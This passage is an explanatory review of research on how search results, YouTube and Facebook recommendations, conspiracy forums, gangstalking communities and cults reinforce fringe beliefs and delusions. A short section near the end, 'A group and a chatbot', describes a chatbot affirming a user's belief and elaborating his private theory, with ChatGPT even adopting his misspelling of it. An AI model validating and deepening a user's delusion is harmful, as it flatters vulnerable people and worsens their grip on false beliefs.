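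Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories. In the first experiment, the increase was 7.2 points, and it was larger for stories from low-quality sites than for those from mainstream ones. Perhaps finding any other coverage makes an unfamiliar story seem real. That would help readers who doubt an accurate report from an obscure outlet, but it would mislead them if the report they doubt is false and a dozen sites have copied it.

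Even the fact-checkers often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a secure verdict, the effect still pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments. The result still undermines the simple advice to "look it up", but it does not show that searching usually misleads people.

Followers of QAnon, a conspiracy movement, tell newcomers to "do the research". Aslett and colleagues suggest that this could work better than telling people what to believe. A Nieman Lab commentary on their paper attributes part of the appeal to the sense of authority people get from feeling that they worked to rediscover the idea. Readers of *Michelle Remembers* knew they were taking somebody's word for it, but a searcher who assembles a similar story from twenty pages can feel that she discovered it herself, even if the same few people wrote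 all twenty.

### The chewing-gum packet

A search can also shape a clinical delusion. *‘Internet Delusions’* (Bell, Grech and colleagues, 2005) describes four patients whose delusions involved the internet. A member of the research group recounted one of the cases on the blog Mind Hacks. A woman who had begun to have paranoid thoughts became suspicious of an ingredient listed on a packet of chewing gum and looked it up. Her searches led her to believe she had uncovered a secret terrorist network. She concluded that the authorities were now targeting her with phone taps and hidden cameras.

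Her paranoia came first, so this is poor evidence that searching made her ill. Mind Hacks presumes that with a different search engine she would have found different pages and had a delusion about something else. Still, she went from doubting an ingredient to believing in an organized plot centered on her. The search gave her material for that plot and may well have made her more certain that she was in danger. A doctor who saw only the final delusion would struggle to tell how much of her certainty came from the illness and how much from the pages.

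Another of the four patients used the internet with a clinician to test a delusional belief as part of cognitive behavioral therapy, and the belief resolved. Mind Hacks explains that claims about technology are often easier to check than claims about spirits, whose powers have no objective limit. The woman with the chewing gum also had the internet, but she started from a suspicion and had nobody with her to suggest another explanation.

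### The case for rabbit holes

Unlike a search engine, a recommendation feed offers material without a query, so it could introduce a person to a fringe belief as well as strengthen one. YouTube's software uses a person's searches and viewing history to predict what they will watch next, and the company has said that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time. Critics feared that if slightly more extreme videos kept people watching, software built to maximize viewing time might lead them down a "rabbit hole", step by step from ordinary politics to white nationalism, or from a moon documentary to a flat Earth.

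Early evidence seemed to implicate YouTube in radicalization. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. It sorted the political channels into the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite", which flirts with white nationalist ideas but disowns them, and the openly extreme "Alt-right". Year after year, people who had at first commented only on the milder channels began commenting on Alt-right ones, at a much higher rate than commenters on ordinary media channels did. By 2018, about half of the people commenting on Alt-right channels also commented on the milder ones.

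Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million YouTube recommendations in mid-2019. Alt-lite material was easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels. Alt-right channels were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

In 2016, a Facebook researcher told colleagues that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups, according to a 2020 Wall Street Journal report. Joining a group is a bigger step than watching a video because the new member then meets other believers.

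Both findings show that people moved towards extreme material, and the Facebook figure also shows how they got there, but neither shows that they would have stayed away without the recommendations. A commenter might have followed a link from another website. Facebook might have recommended an extremist group mainly to people who already belonged to similar ones, and some of them would have found it by searching. Ribeiro and colleagues collected recommendations without personalization, so they could not see what YouTube recommended to any particular viewer.

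Other researchers disputed the claim almost immediately. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube favored mainstream and neutral channels over radical ones. Their conclusion is compatible with the other audit, because a path from mild to extreme videos can exist even if most recommendations lead elsewhere. The path's importance then depends on how many people follow it.

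### Following real viewers

To count those people, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recruited 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension. Between July and December 2020, it recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Chen and colleagues used lists by other researchers and watchdog groups to identify "alternative" channels, which try to legitimize discredited views, and "extremist" ones, such as those of white supremacists.

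Only 15% of the participants watched any alternative channel, and 6% watched any extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers had usually chosen the material. About 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and the figure for alternative videos was about 93%. Roughly half of the views of either kind began on a page outside YouTube.

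Chen and colleagues then defined a rabbit hole by adding one condition at a time. During the study, 7.3% of participants followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, and 5.4% followed one to a more extreme kind of channel than the one they were watching. Leaving out people who already subscribed to the recommended channel reduced the figure to 4.7%, and leaving out those who subscribed to any channel of the same kind reduced it to 3.0%. With all these conditions applied, 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel.

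The estimates shrank because many of the people who clicked had already shown an interest. When someone subscribes to a channel, a recommendation for its next video mostly reminds them of something they already follow. Surveys from 2018 support this explanation. They measured hostility towards women among many of the same participants, and those who scored high spent far more time on these channels in 2020. This is selection, although recommendations may still have kept some of these people watching for longer.

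But removing people with a prior interest may also remove part of the feed's effect. A man who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2017 because YouTube kept suggesting it would count in 2020 as already interested. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that earlier recommendations could even have increased the resentment that the 2018 surveys measured. Their 3.0% is therefore a fair estimate of new rabbit holes among their participants in late 2020, but it offers little evidence of how the existing audience formed.

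### Bots that copy people

The ideal comparison would be between a viewer and an identical viewer who watched only what the algorithm recommended. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with automated accounts. It used the real viewing histories of 125 people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, from a large panel of American desktop users. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only YouTube's recommendations. One chose the top suggestion beside the video, one chose a random suggestion from the same list, and one chose a random suggestion from the homepage.

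Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored how partisan each channel was and made a simple subtraction:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the obedient bot watched

On average, all three kinds of bot that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had watched, the opposite of what we would expect if the algorithm were pulling people towards extremes. The difference was small for viewers of centrist material, but for the heaviest far-right viewers, the recommendations were clearly more moderate than what they had watched. Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit, is a co-author of this paper. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes his conclusion that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably consume less radical content than they typically do.

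In another experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. After about 30 views, almost no far-right suggestions appeared beside the videos, although a few remained on the homepage even after 90. A person who lost interest in a fringe topic could therefore clear most of it from their recommendations fairly quickly.

This is the best evidence against a strong rabbit-hole effect on YouTube, but the subtraction attributes to the viewer's preferences any viewing that the bots that followed recommendations did not reproduce. Suppose YouTube offers twenty videos, one of them extreme, and a viewer always clicks on the extreme one. A bot that picks at random will mostly watch moderate videos, so the viewer's choices will seem to reflect only his preferences, even though YouTube's algorithm kept supplying the extreme videos without pushing him toward them.

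Some researchers still think recommendations push viewers toward extreme content. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued in 2022 that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that such audits can have bots watch a far more extreme mix of videos than any real person does. Results from such bots may therefore describe what the software could do to an imaginary viewer.

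The closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it elsewhere on the web, according to research cited by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. This suggests that for committed users, demand for the content mattered more than which platform supplied it.

### From watching to believing

People can watch a video without accepting what it says. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site resembling YouTube and controlled its recommendations. Participants began with a video on a political issue and then chose what to watch next. For some, most of the recommended videos had the same slant as the one they had just watched,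 while others got an even mix of both sides.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier account of three of these experiments, which covered gun control and the minimum wage. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions. Because the researchers made the slant stronger than YouTube's own, the result is harder to attribute to the company's later improvements.

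However, participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Most adults have already heard plenty about gun control, so another 23 minutes may add little. Videos may have more effect on somebody who spends every evening for a year watching them on a subject their friends have never heard of. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on unusually susceptible people.

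How hostile content is may also matter more than which political side it favors. In an experiment on the social network X during the 2024 US election, changing how much partisan hostility people saw measurably affected polarization, according to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain. Experiments that change only the ideological mix often find little effect, the expert notes. The expert also cautions that the participants' feeds were already full of politics, that the experiment took place at the height of a campaign, and that it measured only short-term effects. Disliking the other party is very different from holding a fringe belief, but anger might spread a claim further than argument would.

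### The missing years and the missing viewers

YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said this halved the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation through recommendations. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots copied viewing histories that began in October 2021. Neither group could therefore test the earlier system that had alarmed critics, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues consider impossible to recreate. YouTube's claim suggests that the critics had a point, because changing the algorithm could hardly have halved that viewing unless the old one had been delivering it. Some of those viewers might have found similar videos another way, but YouTube's figure cannot show how many.

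The studies also cover mobile phones poorly. Chen and colleagues recorded only Chrome and Firefox browsers, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues used browsing histories from desktop computers. People who watch alone in bed late at night are probably using their phones, so the studies may miss that viewing.

A small percentage of YouTube's users can also be a large number of people. The site has more than 250 million active users in the United States. If 1% of them reached an extremist channel through a recommendation they hadn't sought, as in the sample of Chen and colleagues, that would be about 2.5 million people in five months. Most would presumably watch for a minute and leave, but the few who stayed could still outnumber the members of many cults.

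The few people who do most of the extremist viewing are the hardest to study. In a sample of 1,181, they made up 0.6%, or about seven people. The typical heavy viewer of extremist channels spent 16 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 12 minutes for the typical participant. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately included more such viewers, but still had only 17 histories in their most extreme group. People who distrust universities and pollsters may also be the least likely to let a researcher record their browsing. None of these researchers set out to measure delusions, and an average across a thousand volunteers would hardly change if a feed made one of them seriously ill.

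## Online groups of believers

Someone who watches flat-Earth videos alone gets no reply to anything she says. If she comments in the live chat, strangers may reply within seconds and agree with her. Once she knows them, they can teach her, admire her, or expel her from the group.

### What members get from one another

Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025), in *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, interviewed four people who had left online conspiracy communities. Their former beliefs ranged from a flat Earth to a hidden cure for cancer. The sample is tiny, and five of the nine people the researchers approached refused or changed their minds, but the four firsthand accounts agree on many points.

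The interviewees had joined at a bad time in their lives, or had seen others do so. One had lost several relatives and was off work, with long days to fill. Another had withdrawn from other people until the live videos were most of their company. One interviewee said that anyone who typed a current slogan into the chat suddenly had "loads of friends". For a lonely person this is a large reward for little effort, and it comes before the newcomer has to believe much.

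Repeating slogans also helped persuade people. Members kept saying that the horizon looks flat and that nobody can feel the Earth spin, even after critics had answered both points. Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, regardless of who made it.

Members also searched videos and government documents at all hours and shared what they found with one another. A flat-earther who cannot answer an objection can wait for another member to answer it, whereas James Smith, the Liverpool merchant who got pi wrong, had to think of every reply to his critics himself. In 2007 Bell warned clinicians that half an hour online was enough to find "justifying evidence" for almost any fringe belief, and on a forum other members have already done that search.

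Members earned a reputation by contributing. One interviewee, who had never done well at school, felt intelligent for the first time. Another remembered feeling superior to people with PhDs. Some members started their own channels and became minor celebrities within the group.

The friendliness was conditional, however. A member who asked the wrong question risked being shunned or accused of working for the government. Members telephoned some people's employers. One interviewee who left without a word switched on a tablet about six months later and found 128 missed calls from the group.

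All four said they had never quite believed everything. They may be flattering themselves in hindsight. But if they did have doubts, and other members were also hiding theirs because they feared the reaction, the group looked far more certain to each of them than its members really were.

### Group polarization

People who lean the same way on a subject tend to lean further that way after discussing it together. Psychologists call this group polarization. In an experiment published in 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had small groups of French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they generally liked, and Americans, whom they generally disliked. After the discussions, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less.

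This happens partly because discussion spreads arguments. Suppose six people suspect that aircraft are spraying the public with chemicals, and each has two reasons the others haven't heard. After an evening's talk, all six have twelve reasons. If all twelve came from the same video, the group would feel better informed but would have no more information about aircraft than the video contained.

The other common explanation is that people compare themselves with the group. Someone who thought of himself as a strong believer finds that his views are only average there. If he wants to stand out as committed, he has to take a slightly more extreme position, which makes the group's average more extreme too.

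Both processes need a group that already leans one way, as a conspiracy forum clearly does. But the French students discussed ordinary political opinions, and only for a short time. Their experiment is good evidence that talk among like-minded people can strengthen a view, but it doesn't establish how much such talk strengthens the beliefs of someone who has spent two years in a forum or who is psychotic.

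### Ten accounts of mind control

Delusions are usually private, so it is not obvious that people who have them could form a group. Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006), in *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, tested whether some had done so. They collected ten independently published accounts, each by a single author who said that somebody was controlling their mind. They compared these with thirty other personal accounts from the web, ten each about cancer, depression and being stalked.

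Three psychiatrists, who did not know the purpose of the study, read all forty texts on paper, without titles and in the same typeface. They judged whether each writer showed delusions, hallucinations or "passivity symptoms", the sense that an outside force controls one's thoughts or movements. Bell and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average kappa was 0.92 for delusions, 0.90 for passivity symptoms and 0.68 for hallucinations.

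The psychiatrists all judged that the ten mind-control accounts expressed delusions. They also guessed schizophrenia in every case, except that one psychiatrist once chose delusional disorder. None of them had met the writers, and a web page is limited evidence for a diagnosis. But seven of the ten writers mentioned contact with psychiatric services, which makes the judgment more credible.

The writers blamed very different people. One accused the Dutch government and its network of transmitters, another accused the Canadian police and a "telepathic amplifier", and a third accused ex-military neighbors. But they often cited the same evidence. Some mentioned a scientific paper on how human hearing responds to electromagnetic energy, and many cited MKULTRA, a real CIA project that tested ways of altering behavior, mostly with drugs, on people who had not consented. Bell and colleagues took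 the overlap as a sign that the writers exchanged information.

They then collected the hyperlinks on the ten accounts and drew a network, with each website as a point. They compared it with a random network that had the same number of points and links, and with three real social networks from earlier research.

| Network | Average distance | Clustering | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-control websites | 1.57 | 0.158 | 49.3% |
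| Random network of the same size | 4.53 | 0.010 | 1.3% |
| Users of an early computer conferencing system | 1.35 | 0.750 | 49.3% |
| Amateur radio operators | 2.03 | 0.687 | 48.8% |
| University karate club | 2.41 | 0.588 | 40.0% |

Distance is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two points. Clustering is the chance that two neighbors of a point are also linked to each other, and centralization is how much the links concentrate on a few points. The mind-control sites resemble a real community in distance and centralization, and differ sharply from the random network. Their clustering is about sixteen times that of the random network but much lower than in the real groups, so the writers formed fewer tightly linked groups.

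The method probably exaggerated the resemblance. Bell and colleagues found some of the accounts by following links from related pages, which favors well-connected authors. They also gathered links only from the ten accounts, so the links were bound to concentrate there. A hyperlink shows only that one author knew of another's page, not that the two were friends. The shared references are at least as good a sign of a community as the network figures.

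If an online group of believers counted as a community, its members would be covered by the exemption that keeps beliefs shared by a subculture from being classed as delusions. Bell and colleagues pointed out that a patient could then stop counting as delusional by joining such a group online, though he would be as frightened as before.

The exemption makes little sense for a man who decided on his own that the police had put a chip in his brain and went online afterwards, since he did not learn the belief from a subculture. It is much harder to classify someone who had only a vague sense that people were hostile and learned from a forum what to call it.

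### Gangstalking

Targeted individuals believe that a large hidden network is following and harassing them, and they call this gangstalking. Most of what they report is small, such as a cough, a muttered word or a dirty look in the street. Those who see a psychiatrist are often diagnosed with a psychotic illness, and they generally reject the diagnosis.

*Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* (Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, 2021) analyzed 2,749 posts from the summer of 2020 on the largest gangstalking forum, which had 13,598 members. It looked for words that were unusually common compared with everyday British conversation.

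Members used their own terms, including "perps" for the alleged stalkers, "TI" for a targeted individual, and "V2K", or "voice to skull", for a technology that supposedly broadcasts sound into a person's head. Such terms imply an explanation for what they describe. A woman who hears a voice at night could take it for a dream, a neighbor or a symptom, but if she calls it V2K, she assumes that somebody is sending it. Members also wrote that "the gangstalking" had increased, which took its existence for granted.

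Learning the term "gang stalking" can change how people remember their lives. One forum member had previously thought of the harassment as bullying, "and I deserved it for being different". Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, analyzed 50 accounts that targeted individuals had published online, and found that 34% of the writers reinterpreted past events in this way. One had put years of bullying down to bad luck or personal failings, but now attributed it to perpetrators who had sabotaged every opportunity. The new explanation is attractive because people no longer have to blame themselves.

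Members urged one another to gather proof, and some filmed it. Lustig, Brookes and Hunt (2021) examined 50 of these videos in *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube*. The people in them are mostly shopping, parking or walking past, while the person filming explains why this is sinister, sometimes adding slow motion or a red circle. The videographers talk warmly to their viewers, and one began by reminding them that they had asked to see some video. Strangers dislike being filmed, so they stare or become hostile, and the camera records it. A member collecting evidence for the group can therefore provoke behavior that looks like more evidence.

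Many forum members also believed that the perpetrators' whole aim was to make them look mentally ill so that nobody would listen to them. Under this theory, a diagnosis or a worried relative's suggestion to see a doctor is further evidence of the plot.

A few posters, however, told the other members they were insane or needed serious help. Believers also sometimes found another member's story so extreme that they attributed it to illness. Lustig and colleagues think this helped the majority, who could feel sane by comparison. It also meant the group would not endorse every story. Still, when members used words such as "seems", they were speculating about the details of the harassment, not whether it was happening.

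The online accounts that Sheridan and colleagues collected can be roughly compared with an earlier survey of 128 people who reported gangstalking in a questionnaire but had not published their stories. The online writers were significantly more likely to describe a conspiracy by several agencies, an official cover-up and a worldwide program. More of them had found support from fellow victims on the internet, but more also complained of isolation.

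We would expect this if online contact enlarged the plot people believed in but left them lonely, or if people who believed in the biggest plots were the most eager to publish. None of the 50 writers said the stalking had ended, but somebody who had stopped believing in it would have little reason to keep such a page online. The writers did not all trust one another. One thought that most websites for targeted individuals were fakes, full of disinformation and trolls.

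### Who joins, and who goes deeper

Reddit keeps old comments public, so researchers can see what people wrote before they joined a conspiracy forum. *Pathways to conspiracy* (Klein, Clutton and Dunn, 2019) compared 15,370 people who later posted in r/conspiracy, Reddit's main forum for conspiracy theories, with people who never did. Each pair had made a first comment in the same Reddit forum within a day of each other. Before they posted in r/conspiracy, the future members already differed from their pairs in the language they used and in where they posted. This is evidence that r/conspiracy attracted people who were already different, although some may have been influenced by reading it before they posted.

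*What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?* (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2020) compared 30,000 future members of 56 conspiracy forums on Reddit with 30,000 similar users who never joined. The best predictor of joining was the share of a person's conversation elsewhere on Reddit that was with current members. With the other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with nearly five times the odds of joining, compared with about 2.4 times for the same increase in negative language. Future members also tended to receive more replies from current members than they sent them, which might mean that current members were recruiting.

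The pattern might also arise because people with similar interests run into each other. Phadke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching users on the forums they visited, but could not remove it. Even with every factor included, their model classified only 73% of users correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also counted posting as joining, and people can post without believing anything. When Klein and colleagues read the comments of 100 r/conspiracy users, they found that up to nine were skeptics or jokers.

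People's involvement in conspiracy forums varied after they joined. In *Pathways through Conspiracy*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2022) followed 36,314 people from their first comment in r/conspiracy and measured how much of their Reddit activity took place in such forums. People whose share stayed high or rose increasingly used the community's insider language, returned to small-group discussions and moved towards forums that covered every kind of conspiracy. For others, the share fell or was low throughout. Those who drifted away had kept to particular topics, talked in more varied groups and never picked up the language.

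People who join a conspiracy forum do not all follow the same path. The insider language is a useful warning sign, but it may result from commitment rather than cause it. Phadke and colleagues measured where people spent their time, which is an imperfect measure of belief because someone can post less while believing just as much.

Approval from other members may help draw people into conspiracy forums, while habit and a sense of fitting in may keep them there. In *Why Conspiracy Theory Communities Endure*, Batzdorfer, Samory and Banisch analyzed 2.1 million posts by 2,711 users of Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit that closed in 2020. Users came back a little sooner after others had voted for their posts, but votes had less effect on habitual posters. Heavy posters tended to drop out of forums, but this tendency was weaker in conspiracy forums.

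### Leaving QAnon

QAnon began in 2017 with cryptic posts by an anonymous "Q", who claimed to be an insider and said Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Followers interpreted the posts together. They had a community on Reddit from December 2017 until September 12, 2018, when Reddit banned it for repeatedly breaking the site's rules. *Characterizing Reddit Participation of Users Who Engage in the QAnon Conspiracy Theories* (2022) tracked some 13,000 of these early followers. Most had been active on Reddit only since QAnon emerged, and they posted less after the ban.

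Some banned followers may have lost interest, but others probably moved to other platforms. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) lists moves to Parler, Gab and Telegram among the topics of posts by followers' relatives, along with estrangement from the family. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) cites research suggesting that bans may also strengthen members' sense of opposition to everyone else, while milder restrictions might let them encounter other views and leave gradually.

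The same paper draws on a theory that people leave a role by beginning to doubt, looking at alternatives, reaching a turning point and then building a new identity. A man named Jadeja had followed QAnon for two years when he decided to check one of its proofs, which depended on a phrase that Trump had used. According to RNZ's *'I was quite embarrassed'*, a quick search brought up a video of Trump using the phrase on several other occasions, and Jadeja's belief collapsed within minutes. He had told himself that if this proof failed, he was finished with QAnon. A follower who had not already begun to doubt might have dismissed the same video.

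Others gave up when Joe Biden was inaugurated on January 20, 2021, the day many believers had expected Trump to return to office. BuzzFeed News describes one of them, a woman named Vanderbilt, who did not understand what she had been part of until her TikTok followers told her she sounded like somebody leaving a cult.

The people in the flat-Earth interviews left in equally personal ways. When the group asked one of them to support a claim with their professional expertise, that person considered the request unethical and debunked the claim instead. Another gave up their arguments one by one after a long conversation with a man who asked people for the point that most convinced them about September 11 and then tried to refute it. Videos mocking believers had not helped.

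Former believers then have to replace the friends and sense of importance they have lost, and they may be ashamed. One told CNN (2020) that he was still bothered by how joyfully he would have watched Hillary Clinton face a military tribunal. Some find a new group. *Learning from the Ex-Believers*, by Engel, Phadke and Mitra, reports that online recovery communities helped people through the empathy and solidarity of other former believers. r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum for people harmed by QAnon, had 158,000 members by the time of RNZ's report. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) describes how the forum's members answer one another with similar stories while strict moderators keep hostile outsiders away. A QAnon forum comforts people in much the same way, so the method itself is neither good nor bad.

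### Comfort and conviction

A group might also help people who go on believing. A targeted individual who has lost her friends can at least talk to somebody who won't call her crazy. Research on other stigmatized groups offers some support for this. Bell reviewed studies of forums that treat anorexia as a lifestyle. Members swapped tips on hiding missed meals, but some studies found that the forums also gave them a safe place to understand their condition without being judged. In one study of an online depression group, the heaviest users were the most likely to recover.

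Neither comparison fits perfectly. People in a depression group agree that they are depressed and want to get better, whereas the gangstalking forum comforts its members partly by telling them their beliefs are true. Bell and colleagues doubted that such support worked well for "all, if any" of the people with mind-control beliefs. Ken Duckworth, a psychiatrist quoted by Mind Hacks, thought some people might find the support healing and called the internet "a complicating new variable" rather than a cause of mental illness.

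It is also hard to show that these groups make anyone more certain. Nearly all of this research observes people who were already convinced, or at least interested. The ten mind-control writers might have been just as sure without any hyperlinks. A proper test would compare people who began with the same suspicion, only some of whom found a forum, and measure their certainty before and after. The Reddit studies compare before and after, but they measure words and visits rather than certainty.

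Online groups probably do strengthen ordinary conspiracy beliefs. In experiments, discussion among like-minded people strengthens their opinions, and former members of these groups describe the same thing happening to them. The case is weaker for clinical delusions. A forum can clearly supply names, culprits and evidence, but a person with untreated schizophrenia may be certain without anyone's help.

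### A group and a chatbot

Members of an online forum can support someone's belief with accounts of their own experiences. If a woman writes that a gray car has been following her, other members can reply that cars follow them too. To her, these are independent reports. A chatbot has no such experiences to report, so it can only tell her that it believes her.

A group can also make a member important to other people, and can punish her for leaving, for example by telephoning her employer. A chatbot user faces no such punishment when he closes the app. This may be one reason Allan Brooks could give up chronoarithmics so quickly. But Tom Millar held on to his theory for months without such a group, so the difference is far from absolute.

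On the other hand, people in a group get tired, change the subject and want to talk about their own persecution. One poster on the gangstalking forum accused the rapper Lil Wayne of being behind the harassment, but an accusation like that has to compete with those made by other members. Members who want company have a reason to make their stories fit the one the group shares.

Members of a forum tend to merge their private suspicions into one shared story. With a chatbot's help, each user can develop a different story in as much detail as he likes, without having to compromise with other believers or being told by them that he has gone too far. ChatGPT even adopted Brooks's misspelling of his own theory's name.

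## Cults and shared delusions

A member of a cult may eat, work and sleep among fellow believers and go for months without a serious conversation with anyone else, whereas someone who spends the evening on a gangstalking forum still has to go to work the next morning among people who have never heard of it. "Cult" is a loose word and usually an insult, so sociologists prefer "new religious movement". The word "cult" fits best when a group claims most of a member's time, money and loyalty and discourages outside friendships.

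### Becoming a believer

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) is the best-known account of how people join such a group. It draws on more than a year of observation inside the Unification Church, then a small American sect that followed its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the messiah and expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. The public later called its members Moonies. By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark had counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

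They describe conversion as a funnel. In principle, any American could be recruited, but each of seven conditions reduced the number of possible recruits. The names in the table are pseudonyms, and "Miss Lee" was the missionary who brought the message from Korea.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Lasting frustration | Elmer wanted to be a learned man and an inventor but had failed at two colleges |
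| A religious way of explaining problems | A former soldier could not choose between religious and psychiatric explanations, moved back and forth between the group's house and a psychiatric ward, and never converted |
| Searching for a new faith | One man attended Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening |
| A turning point in life | Merwin had just gone bankrupt |
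| Friendship with a member | Elmer worked with Merwin, whose wife was a friend of Miss Lee's first American convert |
| No strong ties outside | Lester knew many people through religious groups but had no close friends |
| Intensive contact with members | Five people agreed with Miss Lee for months but gave her their time and money only after she moved in with some of them |

Frustration and religious searching made people available for conversion, but Lofland and Stark point out that many people with worse troubles never join anything. They doubt the sect had any special appeal for its converts, and think it was simply there when the converts were looking.

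Friendship usually came before belief, and Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Lester, the most intellectual of the converts, entrusted his life to Miss Lee weeks before he could accept her doctrine.

Friends outside the group could draw members away just as strongly. A newly married student began to believe, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in crying and said he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He didn't lose the belief completely until months later. Most converts had nobody close enough to notice what was happening to them.

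Once members lived together, they used the doctrine to explain everything that happened to them, interpreting even trivial events as part of a war between good and evil spirits with themselves at the center. One convert, a soldier, wrote to his family about his new faith, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. The letter hurt him, but he remembered Miss Lee's warning that believers would be tested and took his mother's objection as a sign that he was on the right path. When a convert living with the group wavered, other members could supply explanations like this.

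Converts also paid their wages into a common fund and spent their free time recruiting, and two women left their husbands and children. Such sacrifices make it painful to conclude that one was mistaken, as ten years of work on a proof did for the amateur mathematicians.

Leaving could cost members their home, their income and all their friends at once. They might also have little to go back to. One German immigrant's mother disowned him when he told her about the group. Other movements ask members to cut ties with outsiders themselves. Hare Krishna converts are supposed to stop associating with non-devotees, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment*.

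Even talking about doubts could be risky. The sociologist Eileen Barker lived in British Unification centers for days or weeks at a time. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011), she recalls that members could discuss things with her that they could hardly discuss with anyone else, because they regarded outsiders as satanic and other members might feel obliged to report doubts to the leaders. Many doubts may therefore have gone unheard, as seems to have happened among the flat-earthers.

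An obvious weakness of Lofland and Stark's model is that they built it from the same converts it explains, and converts like to tell stories about how terrible life was before. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared case studies of ten groups, including Mormons, Hare Krishnas and a UFO cult. Only friendship and intensive contact with members seemed indispensable. The other conditions applied only to some groups or were too vague to test. Greil and Rudy also caution that such studies tend to assume everyone in a group converted in the same way.

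A chatbot can offer a version of both remaining conditions. Some users regard it as a friend, and Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for most of his waking hours.

### The brainwashing dispute

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Many people concluded that only mind control could explain the deaths, and the public became suspicious of all such groups. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes a January 1979 survey in Washington, DC, that asked about several movements, including one that did not exist. One in ten people claimed to have heard of the invented cult, and more than a quarter disliked it.

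Some parents were already paying "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith. The justification relied on two testable claims: that a cult's methods were almost impossible to resist and that victims could not recover by themselves.

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential Unification workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join. According to The Spectator's 1984 review of Barker's book on the study, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Another summary gives 8% instead of 10%.

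Most of those who joined had therefore left without being kidnapped. Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. An American study of 104 potential recruits produced very similar results. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners complained to the station. The chair of an anti-cult group insisted that he knew of hundreds who had joined, which could have been true, since most people who joined soon left.

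Those who believe in mind control reply that nobody responsible ever said it worked on everyone, and they consider 4% a remarkable success. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward when he called, and they then went home to their jobs, whereas Moonies became full-time missionaries. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because people who had agreed to stay at a religious workshop were probably much more interested to begin with than people in a stadium.

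Defenders also argue that a practice can be mind control even if it fails on most people, just as a fishing net is still a net even if most fish swim through it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Barker disproved every kind of coercion. But if mind control is defined by what a group does to people, evidence that a group uses such practices does not establish how much belief they produce.

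A stronger reply is that coercion may matter more for keeping members than for recruiting them. Someone could join freely because she likes the people, and find two years later that she has no money, no outside friends and nobody to tell about her doubts. Barker's figures show that most members left anyway, but they don't show how hard leaving was or why the others stayed. The workshops she studied were also all in the London area, while recruiters around San Francisco were known for hiding who they were.

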